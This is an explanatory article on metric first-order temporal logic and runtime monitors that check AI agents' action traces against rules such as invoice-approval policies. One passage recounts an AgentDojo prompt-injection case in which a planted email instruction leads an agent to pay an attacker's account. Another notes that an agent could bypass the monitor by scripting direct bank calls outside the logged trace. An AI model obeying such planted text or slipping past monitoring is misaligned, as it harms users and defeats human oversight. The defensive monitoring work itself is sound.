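# Checking AI Agents' Actions Against Temporal Rules: Metric First-Order Temporal Logic and Runtime Monitoring

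## What does a monitor check when it reads an agent's actions?

Metric first-order temporal logic (MFOTL) is a formal language for stating rules about events in time. A typical rule is that every payment must be approved in the 24 hours before it is made. A runtime monitor is a program that reads a record of events, one event at a time, and reports where the record breaks such a rule. Computer scientists built these tools for ordinary software and hardware, and some now apply them to records of AI agents' actions.

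An AI agent here is a language model with tools, which are functions it can call to do things like query a database, send an email or make a bank transfer. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026), a conceptual paper without experiments, describes agents that receive a task in ordinary language and decide at run time which actions to take, in what order and how many. The same agent may take different steps each time it runs the same task, and the paper reports runs of a handful of steps and runs of thousands. Later steps also use the results of earlier ones. A figure that the agent read from a database in step 2 can end up in an email in step 9, so whether the email is acceptable depends on what came before it.

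### The record and the rule

An event is one recorded action or outcome together with its arguments, such as pay(Acme, 500). A trace is the time-ordered record of an agent's events. Here is the trace of an imaginary agent that handles supplier invoices:

| Time-point | Timestamp (hours) | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | approve(Acme, 500) |
| 2 | 10 | pay(Acme, 500) |
| 3 | 12 | approve(Birch, 900) |
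| 4 | 30 | pay(Acme, 500) |
| 5 | 33 | revoke(Birch, 900) |
| 6 | 35 | pay(Birch, 900) |

A time-point is a position in the trace, and a timestamp is the clock time attached to that position. Several time-points may share one timestamp, as when an agent makes two calls in the same second.

A policy is a rule that a trace must satisfy. This agent's policy is that each payment needs an approval for the same payee and amount that is at most 24 hours old and has not been revoked. The payment at hour 10 satisfies the policy because the matching approval is 10 hours old. The payment at hour 30 violates it because the only approval for Acme and 500 dates from hour 0 and is now 30 hours old. The payment at hour 35 also violates it because the approval for Birch, though only 23 hours old, was revoked at hour 33.

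The policy lets one approval cover more than one payment, which may be more lenient than a finance department would expect. A second payment of 500 to Acme at hour 20 would pass because of the approval at hour 0. Requiring a separate approval for each payment would need a different rule.

*A Brief Account of Runtime Verification* (Leucker and Schallhart, 2008) defines a monitor as a device that reads a finite trace and yields a verdict, which in the simplest case is yes or no. For the invoice agent, it is more useful to have a verdict at each time-point: violations at 4 and 6, and none at 1, 2, 3 and 5. People usually write each policy as a formula and use a general tool to turn it into a monitor, which leaves less room for mistakes than programming each monitor by hand.

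### Why the payment call is not enough

Many safeguards for agents check only the call that the agent is about to make. A checker that receives only this call gets the same input, pay(Acme, 500), at hour 10 and at hour 30, so it must return the same result both times, and one of the two results is wrong. Adding a clock does not fix this, because whether the payment was approved depends on the earlier part of the trace. If the first event were deleted from the trace, the payment at hour 10 would become a violation, even though the call and the time would be unchanged.

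*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) describes two banking runs from AgentDojo, a public benchmark of attacks on tool-using agents. In both runs the agent makes the same three calls: it reads the inbox, looks up past transactions and sends money. In the legitimate run, the inbox holds a supplier's invoice, and the money goes to an account number that the transaction lookup has just returned for that supplier. In the attacked run, the inbox holds a planted instruction to "pay the March difference", and the money goes to an account number that appears only in that email. An account number alone doesn't show whether it came from the bank's records or from a stranger's email.

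Ordinary access control also ignores what the agent has done so far. Kaptein and colleagues write it as a function of only the agent's identity and the type of the proposed action. An agent with permission to read the customer database and permission to send email can leak the database, because the permission list has no entry for the combination. Instructions in the agent's prompt, such as "never send customer data without approval", can cover sequences of actions, but they only make a bad sequence less likely.

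Recording only whether a human has approved something helps a little, but it can still miss bad payments. Kaptein and colleagues propose a sample policy for high-risk agents that reports a violation if the agent attempts an external action with no human approval earlier in the run. If the invoice agent's payments count as external actions, this policy accepts all three, because the approval at hour 0 satisfies it for the rest of the run. To catch the bad payments, the checker must record the payee and amount each approval covered, when it was given, and whether it was later revoked.

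A programmer can check payments without a temporal logic by writing code that keeps a table of approvals and looks up each payment in it, as Kekatos and colleagues concede. They argue that a temporal logic lets people write the policy as a short, separate statement with an exact meaning and use one tested engine to evaluate it. Otherwise, each application has its own state-keeping code, which someone must audit separately. The strength of this argument depends on how many such policies an organisation has and how intricate they are.

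### One run or every run

Checking a trace in this way is part of runtime verification, the field that studies how to decide whether a given run of a system satisfies a given property. Runtime verification grew out of model checking, an older technique that takes a mathematical model of the system and determines whether every possible run of the model satisfies the property. A successful check gives a guarantee in advance. However, somebody must supply the model, the method mainly suits systems with finitely many states, and the number of states tends to increase very rapidly as the system grows.

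Checking a single trace is much easier than checking every trace a system can produce. Leucker and Schallhart show this with nondeterministic finite automata, a simple model of computation. Deciding whether such an automaton accepts a given trace is NLOGSPACE-complete, so it takes very little memory. Deciding whether all the traces of one automaton are also traces of another is PSPACE-complete, and nobody knows an efficient algorithm for problems of that class. Runtime verification also works on a system whose internals are unknown, since it needs only the events that the system emits.

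The main reason to monitor language-model agents rather than verify them in advance is that nobody has a model of such an agent that is both faithful and small enough to search. Kaptein and colleagues add that there is no single behaviour to verify at design time, because the variation between runs is what makes the agent useful. According to *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, verifying a whole system before it runs is currently impractical for pipelines that contain a large language model, and runtime verification provides a complementary kind of assurance. A clean trace from one run doesn't guarantee that the next will be clean, so the monitor has to stay on.

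A monitor can work offline, reading the stored log after the system finishes, or online, receiving each event while the system is still running. An offline check of the invoice agent at hour 40 finds both bad payments, but only after the money has left. An online monitor reports the first bad payment at hour 30, five hours before the second.

According to *Introduction to Runtime Verification*, by Bartocci, Falcone and colleagues, an online monitor gives earlier warning but must process the trace incrementally as it grows, and fast enough not to hold up the system. With the tightest coupling, the system waits after every event until the monitor has processed it. With looser coupling, the two run side by side, but reports may come late. If the monitor receives a proposed action before the agent carries it out, another program can use the verdict to block the action. Offline checking is sometimes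 the only option, for instance when a company rents an agent from a supplier that provides logs but no way to intercept calls.

### What the trace leaves out

Whichever moment one picks, the monitor evaluates only recorded actions. Kekatos and colleagues define an agent's observable behaviour as its user messages, assistant messages, tool calls and tool results, which excludes the model's internal reasoning. A payment to Acme therefore produces the same event and gets the same verdict whether the agent made it out of confusion or as part of a fraud.

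What enters the trace depends on instrumentation, the code that extracts events from the running system and passes them to the monitor. Gaps in instrumentation cause both false alarms and missed violations. If a manager approves a payment by telephone and no one logs the call, the monitor reports a violation that did not happen. If the agent can write and run its own code, it may write a script that contacts the bank directly, so that no pay event reaches the trace and the monitor reports nothing. Kaptein and colleagues treat the claim that an agent stays inside the environment where its actions are visible as an unproven assumption.

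Missing records are common at present. Kekatos and colleagues found no explicit approvals in the 6,899 recorded AgentDojo runs they searched, and AgentDojo and the two other collections of agent runs they examined all lack real timestamps. The invoice policy would be useless on such data because every payment would count as unapproved. The monitor also cannot interpret free text, so it can establish that an approval exists but not that the invoice behind it was honest.

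### Operators for before and after

English is too ambiguous for a machine to check. For example, "after an approval" could mean directly after or at any time after. Temporal logic replaces such phrases with operators that have fixed meanings. The philosopher Arthur Prior introduced temporal operators and also studied a metric version, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Temporal Logic*. In 1977 the computer scientist Amir Pnueli proposed linear temporal logic (LTL) for verifying programs, and most runtime verification languages derive from it.

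LTL starts from plain statements that are true or false at each time-point, such as "the agent pays Birch 900 now". It joins them with the usual "not" (¬), "and" (∧) and "if … then" (→), and adds operators that refer to other time-points:

| Operator | Symbol | True at the current time-point if |
|---|---|---|
| always | □φ | φ holds now and at every later time-point |
| eventually | ◇φ | φ holds now or at some later time-point |
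| until | φ U ψ | ψ holds now or later, and φ holds at every time-point from now up to just before that |
| previously | ●φ | there is a time-point directly before this one, and φ holds there |
| once | ◆φ | φ holds now or held at some earlier time-point |
| since | φ S ψ | ψ holds now or held earlier, and φ has held at every time-point after that, up to and including now |

For "until" and "since", the moment when ψ holds may be the present one. *Runtime Verification under Split Past and Future* (2026) uses the same convention. "Once φ" is shorthand for "true since φ", and "always φ" is shorthand for "not eventually not φ".

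Take the payment to Birch, and let *approve*, *revoke* and *pay* stand for the three events with the arguments Birch and 900. A first attempt at the policy is □(pay → ◆approve): at every time-point, if the agent pays, an approval has occurred at some time. The trace satisfies this formula, since the approval at time-point 3 precedes the payment at time-point 6. The formula takes no account of the revocation. "Since" does:

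□(pay → (¬revoke S approve))

To evaluate the formula at time-point 6, the monitor looks back for an approval and finds one at time-point 3. It then checks for revocations at time-points 4, 5 and 6 and finds one at 5. The part in brackets is therefore false while *pay* is true, so the monitor reports a violation. If the manager had approved Birch again at hour 34, the monitor would have found that approval, with no revocation after it, and reported no violation.

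The same requirements can be written with future operators alone. The formula ¬(¬approve U (pay ∧ ¬approve)) rules out any trace in which the agent makes a payment with no approval at or before it, and at the start of a trace it is true exactly when □(pay → ◆approve) is true. *A Cut-Free Sequent Calculus for the Analysis of Finite-Trace Properties* (2025) contains a similar pair of equivalent formulas for requests and responses. In general, past operators add no expressive power to LTL, a known result restated in *Expressiveness of Extended Bounded Response LTL* (2021). They are still much more convenient for monitoring, because the past-time version reads almost like the English rule and everything it refers to is already in the trace at the moment of payment.

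LTL still can't fully express the invoice policy, for two reasons. First, it can order events but can't measure the time between them. The formula with "since" therefore holds for Acme at hour 30, because an approval occurred and nobody revoked it, regardless of the approval's age. Second, its statements have no variables, so the policy would need a separate formula for each payee and amount, such as Birch and 900 or Acme and 500, and nobody can list them all beforehand. MFOTL addresses both problems. It is "metric" because it can set limits on elapsed time, and "first-order" because it has variables that range over payees and amounts.

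### Violations that show and violations that never do

Some policies are a poor fit for any monitor, however expressive the language. The distinction between safety and liveness explains why. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) gave what became the standard definitions of both. It treats a run as infinite and a property P as the set of runs that satisfy the rule.

P is a safety property if every run that violates P has a finite beginning that cannot be extended to a run that satisfies P. Informally, some bad thing must not happen, and if it does, it happens at an identifiable point and nothing later can repair it. The invoice policy is a safety property. After the payment at hour 30, the trace permanently violates the policy. An approval at hour 31 changes nothing, because the policy requires approval before payment.

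P is a liveness property if every finite trace has some continuation that lies in P. Informally, something good must eventually happen. "Every approved payment eventually goes out" is an example. Suppose the invoice agent's trace continues with approve(Cedar, 200) at hour 40 and then contains no payment to Cedar for a month. The payment may still come next week, so no finite trace shows a violation. The monitor also can't declare success when the payment arrives, because the next approval may go unpaid. Leucker and Schallhart use a third verdict, "inconclusive", for traces that don't determine whether the property holds. Bartocci and colleagues use rules of this form, "whenever p holds, q holds in the future", to show when monitoring is not worth the effort.

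Many rules combine safety and liveness. "The agent makes no payment until a supervisor signs off" is a safety property if the rule allows the supervisor never to sign off. Read as LTL's "until", it also requires the supervisor to sign off eventually, which is a liveness property. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property, so a monitor that reads finite traces can report violations of only the safety part.

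Adding a deadline to a rule often lets a monitor detect when the rule has been broken. "Every approved payment goes out within 48 hours" is a safety property because a violation is certain once the 48 hours have passed without a payment. If a payment to Cedar is approved at hour 40 and hasn't gone out by hour 88, the monitor can report the violation at the first event stamped later than hour 88.

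## How does metric first-order temporal logic state a rule about the past?

MFOTL extends linear temporal logic in two steps. Metric temporal logic (MTL) adds time windows, and MFOTL then adds variables and quantifiers.

### Windows on the operators

Ron Koymans described MTL in 1990 as a language for real-time properties. Each temporal operator in MTL has a window, which is an interval of elapsed time counted from the current timestamp. The operator applies only within that window.

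Let *approve* stand for the approval of 500 for Acme. The MTL formula ◆[0,24] approve is true only if that approval happened between 0 and 24 hours ago. It is therefore true at hour 10 and false at hour 30, whereas ◆ approve, which has no time interval, is true at both hours.

A window can start later than zero. In *Policy Monitoring in First-order Temporal Logic*, a 2010 talk on compliance rules, Basin gives the example of a bank where an employee must authorise every large transaction between 2 and 20 days before it goes ahead. The window starts at 2 days, so an authorisation given one day before the transaction is too recent to count. An operator with no stated window has the window [0,∞), which makes it the ordinary LTL operator.

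### Events with arguments

MTL still has no variables. MFOTL, which adds them, came from database research. Jan Chomicki studied temporal integrity constraints, which are conditions on how a database may change over time, such as "no employee's salary ever falls". *Runtime Monitoring of Metric First-order Temporal Properties* (Basin, Klaedtke and colleagues, 2008) takes the logic from Chomicki's work and presents a monitor for a larger part of it, including rules that refer to events a limited time in the future.

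MFOTL replaces the plain statements of LTL with predicates that take arguments. In approve(p, a), the variable p stands for a payee and a for an amount. An argument can also be a constant, as in approve(Acme, 500). The simplest formulas are either a predicate with its arguments or a comparison such as a < 1000. Larger formulas combine these using ¬, ∧, the quantifier ∃x ("there is an x such that") and the temporal operators previously, next, since and until, each of which has a window.

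Everything else is an abbreviation. For example, ∀x. φ ("for every x, φ") is short for ¬∃x. ¬φ, and "once within a window" is short for "true since within that window". Basin, Krstić and colleagues point out in *Correct and Efficient Policy Monitoring, a Retrospective* that without arguments and quantifiers, the logic reduces to MTL.

Each time-point in the trace has a timestamp and a finite set of events. Timestamps are whole numbers that never decrease and cannot stay the same forever. The values in the events come from an infinite domain, such as all integers and strings.

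### When a formula is true

Whether a formula is true depends on the trace, the time-point i at which we evaluate it, and the values of its variables. In the table, τᵢ is the timestamp of time-point i, and I is a window.

| Formula | True at time-point i if |
|---|---|
| approve(p, a) | the set of events at i contains approve with the current values of p and a |
| ∃x. φ | φ is true at i for at least one value of x |
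| ●I φ (previously) | i is not the first time-point, τᵢ − τᵢ₋₁ is in I, and φ is true at i − 1 |
| ◆I φ (once) | for some j ≤ i, τᵢ − τⱼ is in I and φ is true at j |
| φ SI ψ (since) | for some j ≤ i, τᵢ − τⱼ is in I, ψ is true at j, and φ is true at every k with j < k ≤ i |
| φ UI ψ (until) | for some j ≥ i, τⱼ − τᵢ is in I, ψ is true at j, and φ is true at every k with i ≤ k < j |

"Next" mirrors "previously" and refers to time-point i + 1. In "since" and "until", the window limits only the distance to the time-point where ψ is true. The formula φ must hold at every time-point in between.

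"Previously φ" is false if φ was false at the previous time-point, if the gap to that time-point falls outside the window, or if there is no earlier time-point. Because of the third case, the formula ¬●true is true only at the first time-point. Basin and colleagues use it in their 2008 paper to state that a program variable starts at 0.

"Until" suits rules that put something on hold. Suppose that the bank can flag a payee as doubtful, and that the agent must then stop paying this payee until a manager clears the flag, which must happen within 48 hours:

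□ ∀p. (flag(p) → ((¬∃a. pay(p, a)) U[0,48] clear(p)))

This rule is violated if the agent pays the flagged payee before the manager clears it, or if 48 hours pass with no clearance.

### The invoice policy, with and without revocation

Leaving revocation aside for the moment, the invoice policy is:

□ ∀p. ∀a. (pay(p, a) → ◆[0,24] approve(p, a))

The two universal quantifiers range over infinitely many pairs of payee and amount. At any time-point, almost all of these pairs satisfy the formula trivially, because the agent is not paying that amount to that payee. Only a pair that appears in a pay event can violate it.

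The variables also tie the payment to its own approval. If the right-hand side were ◆[0,24] ∃q. ∃b. approve(q, b), any approval in the previous 24 hours would satisfy the rule. The payment to Acme at hour 30 would then pass, because the manager had approved a payment to Birch 18 hours earlier.

"Since" brings in the revocation:

□ ∀p. ∀a. (pay(p, a) → (¬revoke(p, a) S[0,24] approve(p, a)))

The two formulas agree on the Acme payments and disagree on the Birch payment:

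| Payment | Age of the matching approval | Revoked in between? | With "once" | With "since" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acme, 500, hour 10 | 10 hours | no | satisfied | satisfied |
| Acme, 500, hour 30 | 30 hours | no | violated | violated |
| Birch, 900, hour 35 | 23 hours | yes, at hour 33 | satisfied | violated |

The payment at hour 10 satisfies the clause for "since" with j = 1. The approval is at time-point 1, the difference 10 − 0 lies in the window, and time-point 2, the only one to check for a revocation, has none. At hour 30, both formulas are false because the only approval of 500 for Acme is at time-point 1, and 30 − 0 lies outside the window. At hour 35, the "once" formula is true with j = 3, because 35 − 12 = 23 lies in the window. The "since" formula is false because of the revocation at time-point 5, as in the LTL version.

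A revocation counts only if its arguments match those of the payment. If the manager had revoked an approval of 700 for Birch, the payment of 900 would have passed.

The "since" part needs brackets because, by the convention of the 2008 paper, Boolean connectives group more tightly than temporal operators. Without the brackets, the formula pay(p, a) → ¬revoke(p, a) S[0,24] approve(p, a) means (pay(p, a) → ¬revoke(p, a)) S[0,24] approve(p, a), which requires a recent approval even when there is no payment.

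### Conditions that last

An approval happens at one moment, but being someone's manager lasts for months. A log usually records only the start and the end of such a condition. Basin recovers the period in between with "since":

manager(m, e) := ¬manager_end(m, e) S manager_start(m, e)

In other words, m is e's manager if m became e's manager at some point and has not stopped since. Basin uses this definition in a rule for an institute whose employees publish reports. An employee's manager must approve each report at most 10 days before it comes out:

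□ ∀e. ∀r. (publish(e, r) → ◆[0,11) ∃m. (manager(m, e) ∧ approve(m, r)))

In the sample log, Alice becomes Bob's manager on 1 January and approves report 248 on 9 March, and Bob publishes it on 13 March. The rule holds because the approval came from Bob's manager and was 4 days old when he published the report.

The position of manager(m, e) affects the formula's meaning. Here it is inside the "once", so the monitor evaluates it at the time of the approval. If Alice had left on 11 March, the publication would still have complied with the rule. With ∃m. (manager(m, e) ∧ ◆[0,11) approve(m, r)), the monitor would evaluate manager(m, e) at the time of publication and report a violation in that case. The English sentence "managers must approve the reports" fits both versions, so the institute has to choose one.

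Definitions of this kind also depend on the monitor receiving the start event. A monitor switched on in February would not have received Alice's appointment and would have reported Bob's publication as a violation. One remedy is to send the monitor a start event for every current manager when switching it on.

### Separation of duty and the Chinese Wall

Security policies were among the first serious uses of MFOTL. *Monitoring security policies with metric first-order temporal logic* (2010) formalises two classic policies, separation of duty and the Chinese Wall. It also formalises rules for regulatory compliance and for usage control, which governs what people may do with data once they have it. The paper uses these formulas directly as input to a monitor and measures the monitor's performance to test whether the approach is practical.

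Separation of duty prevents fraud and error by requiring several people for a critical process. Organisations usually state it in terms of roles. Users take on roles that carry permissions, and some pairs of roles, such as "approver" and "payer", are mutually exclusive. The strictest version forbids giving one user both roles. A looser version lets a user hold both, but not activate both in one login session. In Basin's formalisation, with the predicate names spelled out, the looser version is:

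□ ∀r. ∀r′. (exclusive(r, r′) → ¬∃s. (active(s, r) ∧ (¬end(s) S active(s, r′))))

The part with "since" is true if role r′ was active in session s at some time and the session has not ended since then. The formula therefore forbids a session in which r is active now and r′ is or was active. It assumes that each session belongs to a single user throughout.

A third version in the same talk lets a user activate both roles in one session, as long as the user doesn't use both on the same object, such as an invoice. Its formula also looks back only to the start of the session, so a user could approve an invoice, log out, log in again and pay it without violating either formula.

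A log that records the user and the invoice number closes this gap:

□ ∀u. ∀n. (pay(u, n) → ¬◆ approve(u, n))

This formula doesn't mention sessions, so logging out makes no difference. It does rely on the log having one name per person.

The Chinese Wall comes from a 1989 paper by David Brewer and Michael Nash. It is a rule for people such as consultants, who work for competing companies. Once a consultant has read the files of one company, the files of its competitors are off limits. One way to write it is:

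□ ∀u. ∀c. ∀d. ((read(u, c) ∧ competitor(c, d)) → ¬◆ read(u, d))

A consultant who has read neither of two competing banks' files may open either bank's, but opening one bank's files rules out the other's. A fixed table of permissions can't express this, because the forbidden bank depends on what the consultant has already read. The "once" has no window, so an old access never expires. If a firm lifts the restriction after two years, the "once" needs a two-year window. As with managers, the position of competitor(c, d) matters. It is outside the "once", so the monitor uses the list of competitors at the time of the new access. A merger or a new rivalry can therefore change which files the consultant may open next.

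### Rules from banks and hospitals

Basin's talk also contains rules modelled on American banking and health-records law. These often combine past and future operators. One hospital rule is that the central database must drop a patient's record within 14 days of the patient's release, unless the patient returns in that time:

□ ∀p. (release(p) → ◇[0,15) (delete(db, p) ∨ hospitalize(p)))

A second rule requires that the hospital copied the record to an archive at most 7 days before the deletion. A third requires the archive to keep its copy for at least 8 years. The window in the third formula is [0,9) in years, while the first two formulas use days. A trace has only one clock, so monitoring all three rules together requires converting the 8 years into about 2,922 days.

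Basin lists some requirements that are too vague to formalise, such as that data must be "securely stored", and others that cannot be checked from a trace, such as that a contingency plan should be in place. It can also be hard to match a policy to the events a system can log. A hospital can log a delete command, but a policy that data "must be deleted" may also cover backups and printed copies. Basin considers MFOTL a good fit once these problems are resolved, but says that resolving them is hard.

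### Sums and counts

Many limits apply to totals. *Monitoring of temporal first-order properties with aggregations* (Basin, Klaedtke and colleagues, 2015) starts with a rule against credit-card fraud that forbids any user from withdrawing more than $10,000 within 31 days. Plain MFOTL has no operator for adding up the withdrawals, so the paper extends it with aggregation operators modelled on those of the database language SQL, including sum, count, average, minimum and maximum.

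Suppose that the invoice agent may pay any one payee at most 900 in 24 hours. In the notation of the later retrospective, this is:

□ ∀p. ∀s. ((s ← SUM(a; p) ◆[0,24] pay(p, a)) → s ≤ 900)

The expression before the arrow → defines s as the sum of the amounts a for payee p. To compute s, the monitor finds every pair (p, a) for which ◆[0,24] pay(p, a) is currently true, groups the pairs by payee and adds up the amounts in each group.

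This formulation misses a violation at hour 30. The agent paid Acme 500 at hour 10 and another 500 at hour 30, so the total for the last 24 hours is 1,000, which exceeds the cap. But the formula ◆[0,24] pay(p, a) is only true or false of a pair, so it doesn't record how many times the agent made the payment (Acme, 500). The monitor therefore counts the 500 once and reports no violation.

Basin and colleagues illustrate the same problem with a user called Bob, who withdraws 9 and 3 on one day and, three days later, another 3. Their formula gives a total of 12 instead of 15.

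Tests can easily miss this mistake because only identical payments merge. If the second payment to Acme had been 501, the monitor would have computed the correct sum of 1,001 and caught the violation. Identical payments are common, since rent and subscriptions cost the same each time. Somebody can also split a large payment into equal parts to stay under a limit, and the monitor would then count ten payments of 500 to Acme in a day as 500 in total.

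To count equal payments separately, the formula needs something that distinguishes them. The built-in predicate ts(t) supplies the timestamp, so ◆[0,24] (pay(p, a) ∧ ts(t)) is true of both (Acme, 500, 10) and (Acme, 500, 30), and the sum is 1,000. Two equal payments in the same hour would still merge. Adding the number of the time-point separates them unless they share a time-point, because the events at a time-point form a set, which cannot contain the same event twice. The only complete fix is for the system to give each payment its own identifier n and log it as pay(n, p, a).

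With identifiers, the rule is violated at hour 30 and again at hour 33, when a manager revokes the approval for Birch. The agent pays nobody at hour 33, but the "always" at the start of the rule applies to every time-point, and the payment from hour 10 is only 23 hours old, so it is still in the window. At hour 35 that payment drops out of the window, and the total for Acme falls back to 500. To get one report per offending payment, the rule's author can add the condition that the agent is paying p at the current time-point.

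SQL avoids the merging by default, because its tables can contain the same row several times. Basin and colleagues did not copy this behaviour because, if a formula could be true of a pair twice, they would have to define how many times "φ or ψ" is true of a pair that satisfies both. Adding the two numbers makes "φ or φ" different from φ, and taking the larger number breaks other standard laws of logic. Negation is harder still, since it isn't clear how many times something is false.

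Counting has a trap of its own. Suppose that each payment needs approvals from at least two managers, and that approve now has the manager m as an extra argument:

□ ∀p. ∀a. ∀c. ((pay(p, a) ∧ (c ← CNT(m; p, a) ◆[0,24] approve(m, p, a))) → c ≥ 2)

If one manager has approved the payment, c is 1 and the monitor reports a violation. If no manager has approved it, the count produces no result instead of 0, because the 2015 paper defines a grouped count that way for an empty group. The left-hand side of the implication is then false for every c, so the formula holds and the monitor does not report the payment. A separate requirement that at least one approval exists solves this.

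### The present event

"Once" includes the current time-point, since the clause allows j = i. Under the basic invoice policy, an approval at the same time-point as the payment is therefore enough. The company may want this, but the policy may also let through an approval that someone entered together with the payment.

The rule that each approval covers only one payment shows how this can ruin a formula. A natural first attempt, leaving revocation aside, is "no payment since the approval":

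□ ∀p. ∀a. (pay(p, a) → (¬pay(p, a) S[0,24] approve(p, a)))

"Since" requires its left side to hold up to and including the present, and at present the agent is paying. So the formula reports every payment as a violation, except one whose approval stands at the same time-point. The check for earlier payments must stop one time-point before the current one, which is a job for "previously":

□ ∀p. ∀a. (pay(p, a) → (◆[0,24] approve(p, a) ∧ ●(¬pay(p, a) S approve(p, a))))

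This rule accepts the payment at hour 10 and would reject a second payment of 500 to Acme at hour 20. The window has to stay outside the "previously", because a window inside it would count back from the previous time-point. At hour 30, ●◆[0,24] approve(Acme, 500) is evaluated at hour 12, when the approval was only 12 hours old, so the formula is true and the rule would accept the stale approval. Even with the corrected rule, if a manager approves the same payment twice in a row, the agent can use only one of the two approvals.

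One of Basin's published bank rules has a similar side effect. If a customer has been involved in a suspicious transaction in the last 30 days, the bank must report each of that customer's transactions within 2 days. The formula treats a transaction as suspicious if the bank reports it within 5 days. With this part as a separate definition, and with trans(c, n, b) for transaction n of amount b by customer c, the rule is:

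suspicious(c, u) := ∃b. (trans(c, u, b) ∧ ◇[0,6) report(u))

□ ∀c. ∀n. ∀b. ((trans(c, n, b) ∧ ◆[0,31) ∃u. suspicious(c, u)) → ◇[0,3) report(n))

The formula allows u to be n itself. Suppose a customer makes a single large transaction and the bank reports it 4 days later. Another rule in the talk gives the bank 5 days to report large transactions, so this should be allowed. But the transaction now counts as the customer's suspicious transaction, and the bank did not report it within 2 days, so the bank violates the formula. In effect, the formula shortens the 5-day deadline to 2 days. Requiring u to differ from n removes this side effect.

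Events that share a time-point cause a smaller problem in the policy with revocation. "Since" rules out a revocation only after the time-point of the approval, so if the log puts an approval and its revocation at the same time-point, the formula treats the approval as valid. A revocation at the same time-point as the payment still blocks the payment.

### The edges of the window

Square brackets include an endpoint, and round brackets exclude it. Most windows in the papers by Basin's group include the start and exclude the end. The 2008 paper, for example, translates "within 5 time units" as [0,6), which contains the same values as [0,5] because timestamps are whole numbers. The invoice policy's 24-hour window is therefore [0,25). Copying the 24 from the English rule and writing [0,24) makes the policy slightly stricter, because an approval exactly 24 hours old would then have expired.

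The upper bound of the interval is sometimes the number in the English rule and sometimes one more. In the withdrawal rule, a period of 31 days becomes [0,31), because today and the 30 days before it make 31. In the rule about reports, "at most 10 days before" becomes [0,11), because a difference of 10 days is still allowed.

The unit of the timestamps also matters. If the log rounds times down to the hour, an approval at 9:00 and a payment at 9:59 the next day appear 24 hours apart, so the payment passes even though the actual gap is almost 25 hours. With timestamps in seconds and the window [0,86400], the monitor would report the payment.

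## Which rules can be monitored, and when is a verdict final?

A monitor may be unable to use a formula even if the formula's meaning is clear. The formula's truth may depend on events that have not happened yet, or part of it may be true of infinitely many values, which cannot all be stored in a table.

### Waiting for the future

The invoice policy refers only to the past, so if events arrive in order, the verdict on a payment is immediate and final. Now suppose that the company also requires a receipt for every payment within 48 hours:

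□ ∀p. ∀a. (pay(p, a) → ◇[0,48] receipt(p, a))

Vegliach's master's thesis, *Monitoring of data-centric business rules and processes* (2013), uses a scheme by Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart in which the verdict is "true" if every possible continuation of the trace satisfies the formula, "false" if every continuation violates it, and "not yet known" otherwise. True and false are therefore final. When the agent pays, the verdict on "a receipt eventually arrives" is "not yet known", which Leucker and Schallhart call "inconclusive". Some other schemes treat the trace so far as if it were complete. Under those, the verdict on the same rule is false until the receipt arrives and then becomes true, so a program that acts on the first verdict may act wrongly.

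The wording of a requirement determines which final verdicts are possible:

| Requirement on a payment at hour t | Verdict becomes true | Verdict becomes false |
|---|---|---|
| an approval in the last 24 hours | at hour t | at hour t |
| a receipt within 48 hours | when the receipt arrives | at the first timestamp later than t + 48 |
| a receipt at some later time | when the receipt arrives | never |
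| no chargeback at any later time | never | when a chargeback arrives |

The 2008 monitor by Basin and colleagues accepts only formulas of the form □φ in which every "until" inside φ, and so every "eventually", has a finite time window. This excludes the last two requirements as written. "Since" and "once" may look back without limit.

The chargeback rule is easy to reword so that it refers only to the past, because "no chargeback follows a payment" means the same as "no chargeback has a payment before it". The open-ended receipt rule can't be reworded this way, so it needs a deadline.

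The restriction also excludes some safety properties. Every safety property in LTL can be written as "always" followed by a past-only formula, but Basin and colleagues note that some safety properties in MFOTL have no equivalent of the form □φ in which all of φ's future windows are finite.

For the formulas it accepts, the 2008 paper proves that the monitor eventually reaches every time-point and reports exactly the values that violate φ there. It doesn't promise to do so as soon as possible. The algorithm waits for the 48-hour window to close even if the receipt arrives after an hour. This does no harm when the requirement holds, but it matters when one formula joins two requirements:

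□ ∀p. ∀a. (pay(p, a) → (◆[0,24] approve(p, a) ∧ ◇[0,48] receipt(p, a)))

A payment without an approval violates this formula at once. However, the algorithm evaluates the formula only when it has results for all the temporal parts, so it reports the violation two days late. Monitoring the two requirements as separate formulas avoids the delay.

The proof also assumes that timestamps in the trace keep advancing. If the agent makes a payment and then does nothing else, no later timestamp arrives, and the monitor cannot detect that 48 hours have passed. The usual fix is to send the monitor clock events, which are time-points with a timestamp and no actions. If one is sent every hour, the report is at most about an hour late.

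Clock events can interfere with rules that use "previously" or "next". If the agent must check a payee's details immediately before paying, the natural formula is pay(p, a) → ● check(p). A clock event between the check and the payment causes a false alarm, because the time-point just before the payment is empty.

### Violations that are already certain

Sometimes a violation is certain before it happens. Suppose the company keeps its 48-hour deadline for approved payments and adds a cooling-off rule that forbids payment in the 72 hours after an approval. Once a manager approves 200 for Cedar at hour 40, the agent will break one of the rules whatever it does. A monitor for both rules still reports nothing until the agent pays too early or hour 88 passes without a payment.

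An ideal monitor would report the violation at hour 40. Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart gave a method that builds such a monitor for LTL from automata. Vegliach showed that no algorithm can do the same for a first-order temporal logic.

The argument starts from Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 proof that no algorithm can determine, for every sentence of ordinary first-order logic, whether the sentence is true in some finite structure. Ordinary first-order logic has quantifiers but no temporal operators, and a finite structure is a finite set of individuals with some relations among them.

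Vegliach turns the sentence into a temporal formula by representing a structure as the events at one time-point. An extra event d(x) records that x is one of the structure's individuals, and every quantifier ranges only over the recorded individuals. Some trace satisfies the resulting formula exactly when the original sentence is true in some finite structure.

Suppose a monitor always detected a violation at the earliest possible moment. If the sentence is true in no finite structure, every trace violates the formula, so the monitor would have to return "false" before the first event. Otherwise it would return "not yet known". Its first output would therefore show whether the sentence is true in some finite structure, and Trakhtenbrot's theorem says no algorithm can determine this for every sentence.

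Vegliach's logic is not MFOTL and has no time windows, but the same argument applies to MFOTL. Each time-point in MFOTL also contains a finite set of events, which can describe any finite structure. If φ is the translated sentence, the policy "always φ" has a satisfying trace exactly when some finite structure satisfies φ, because the trace can repeat the events that describe that structure forever.

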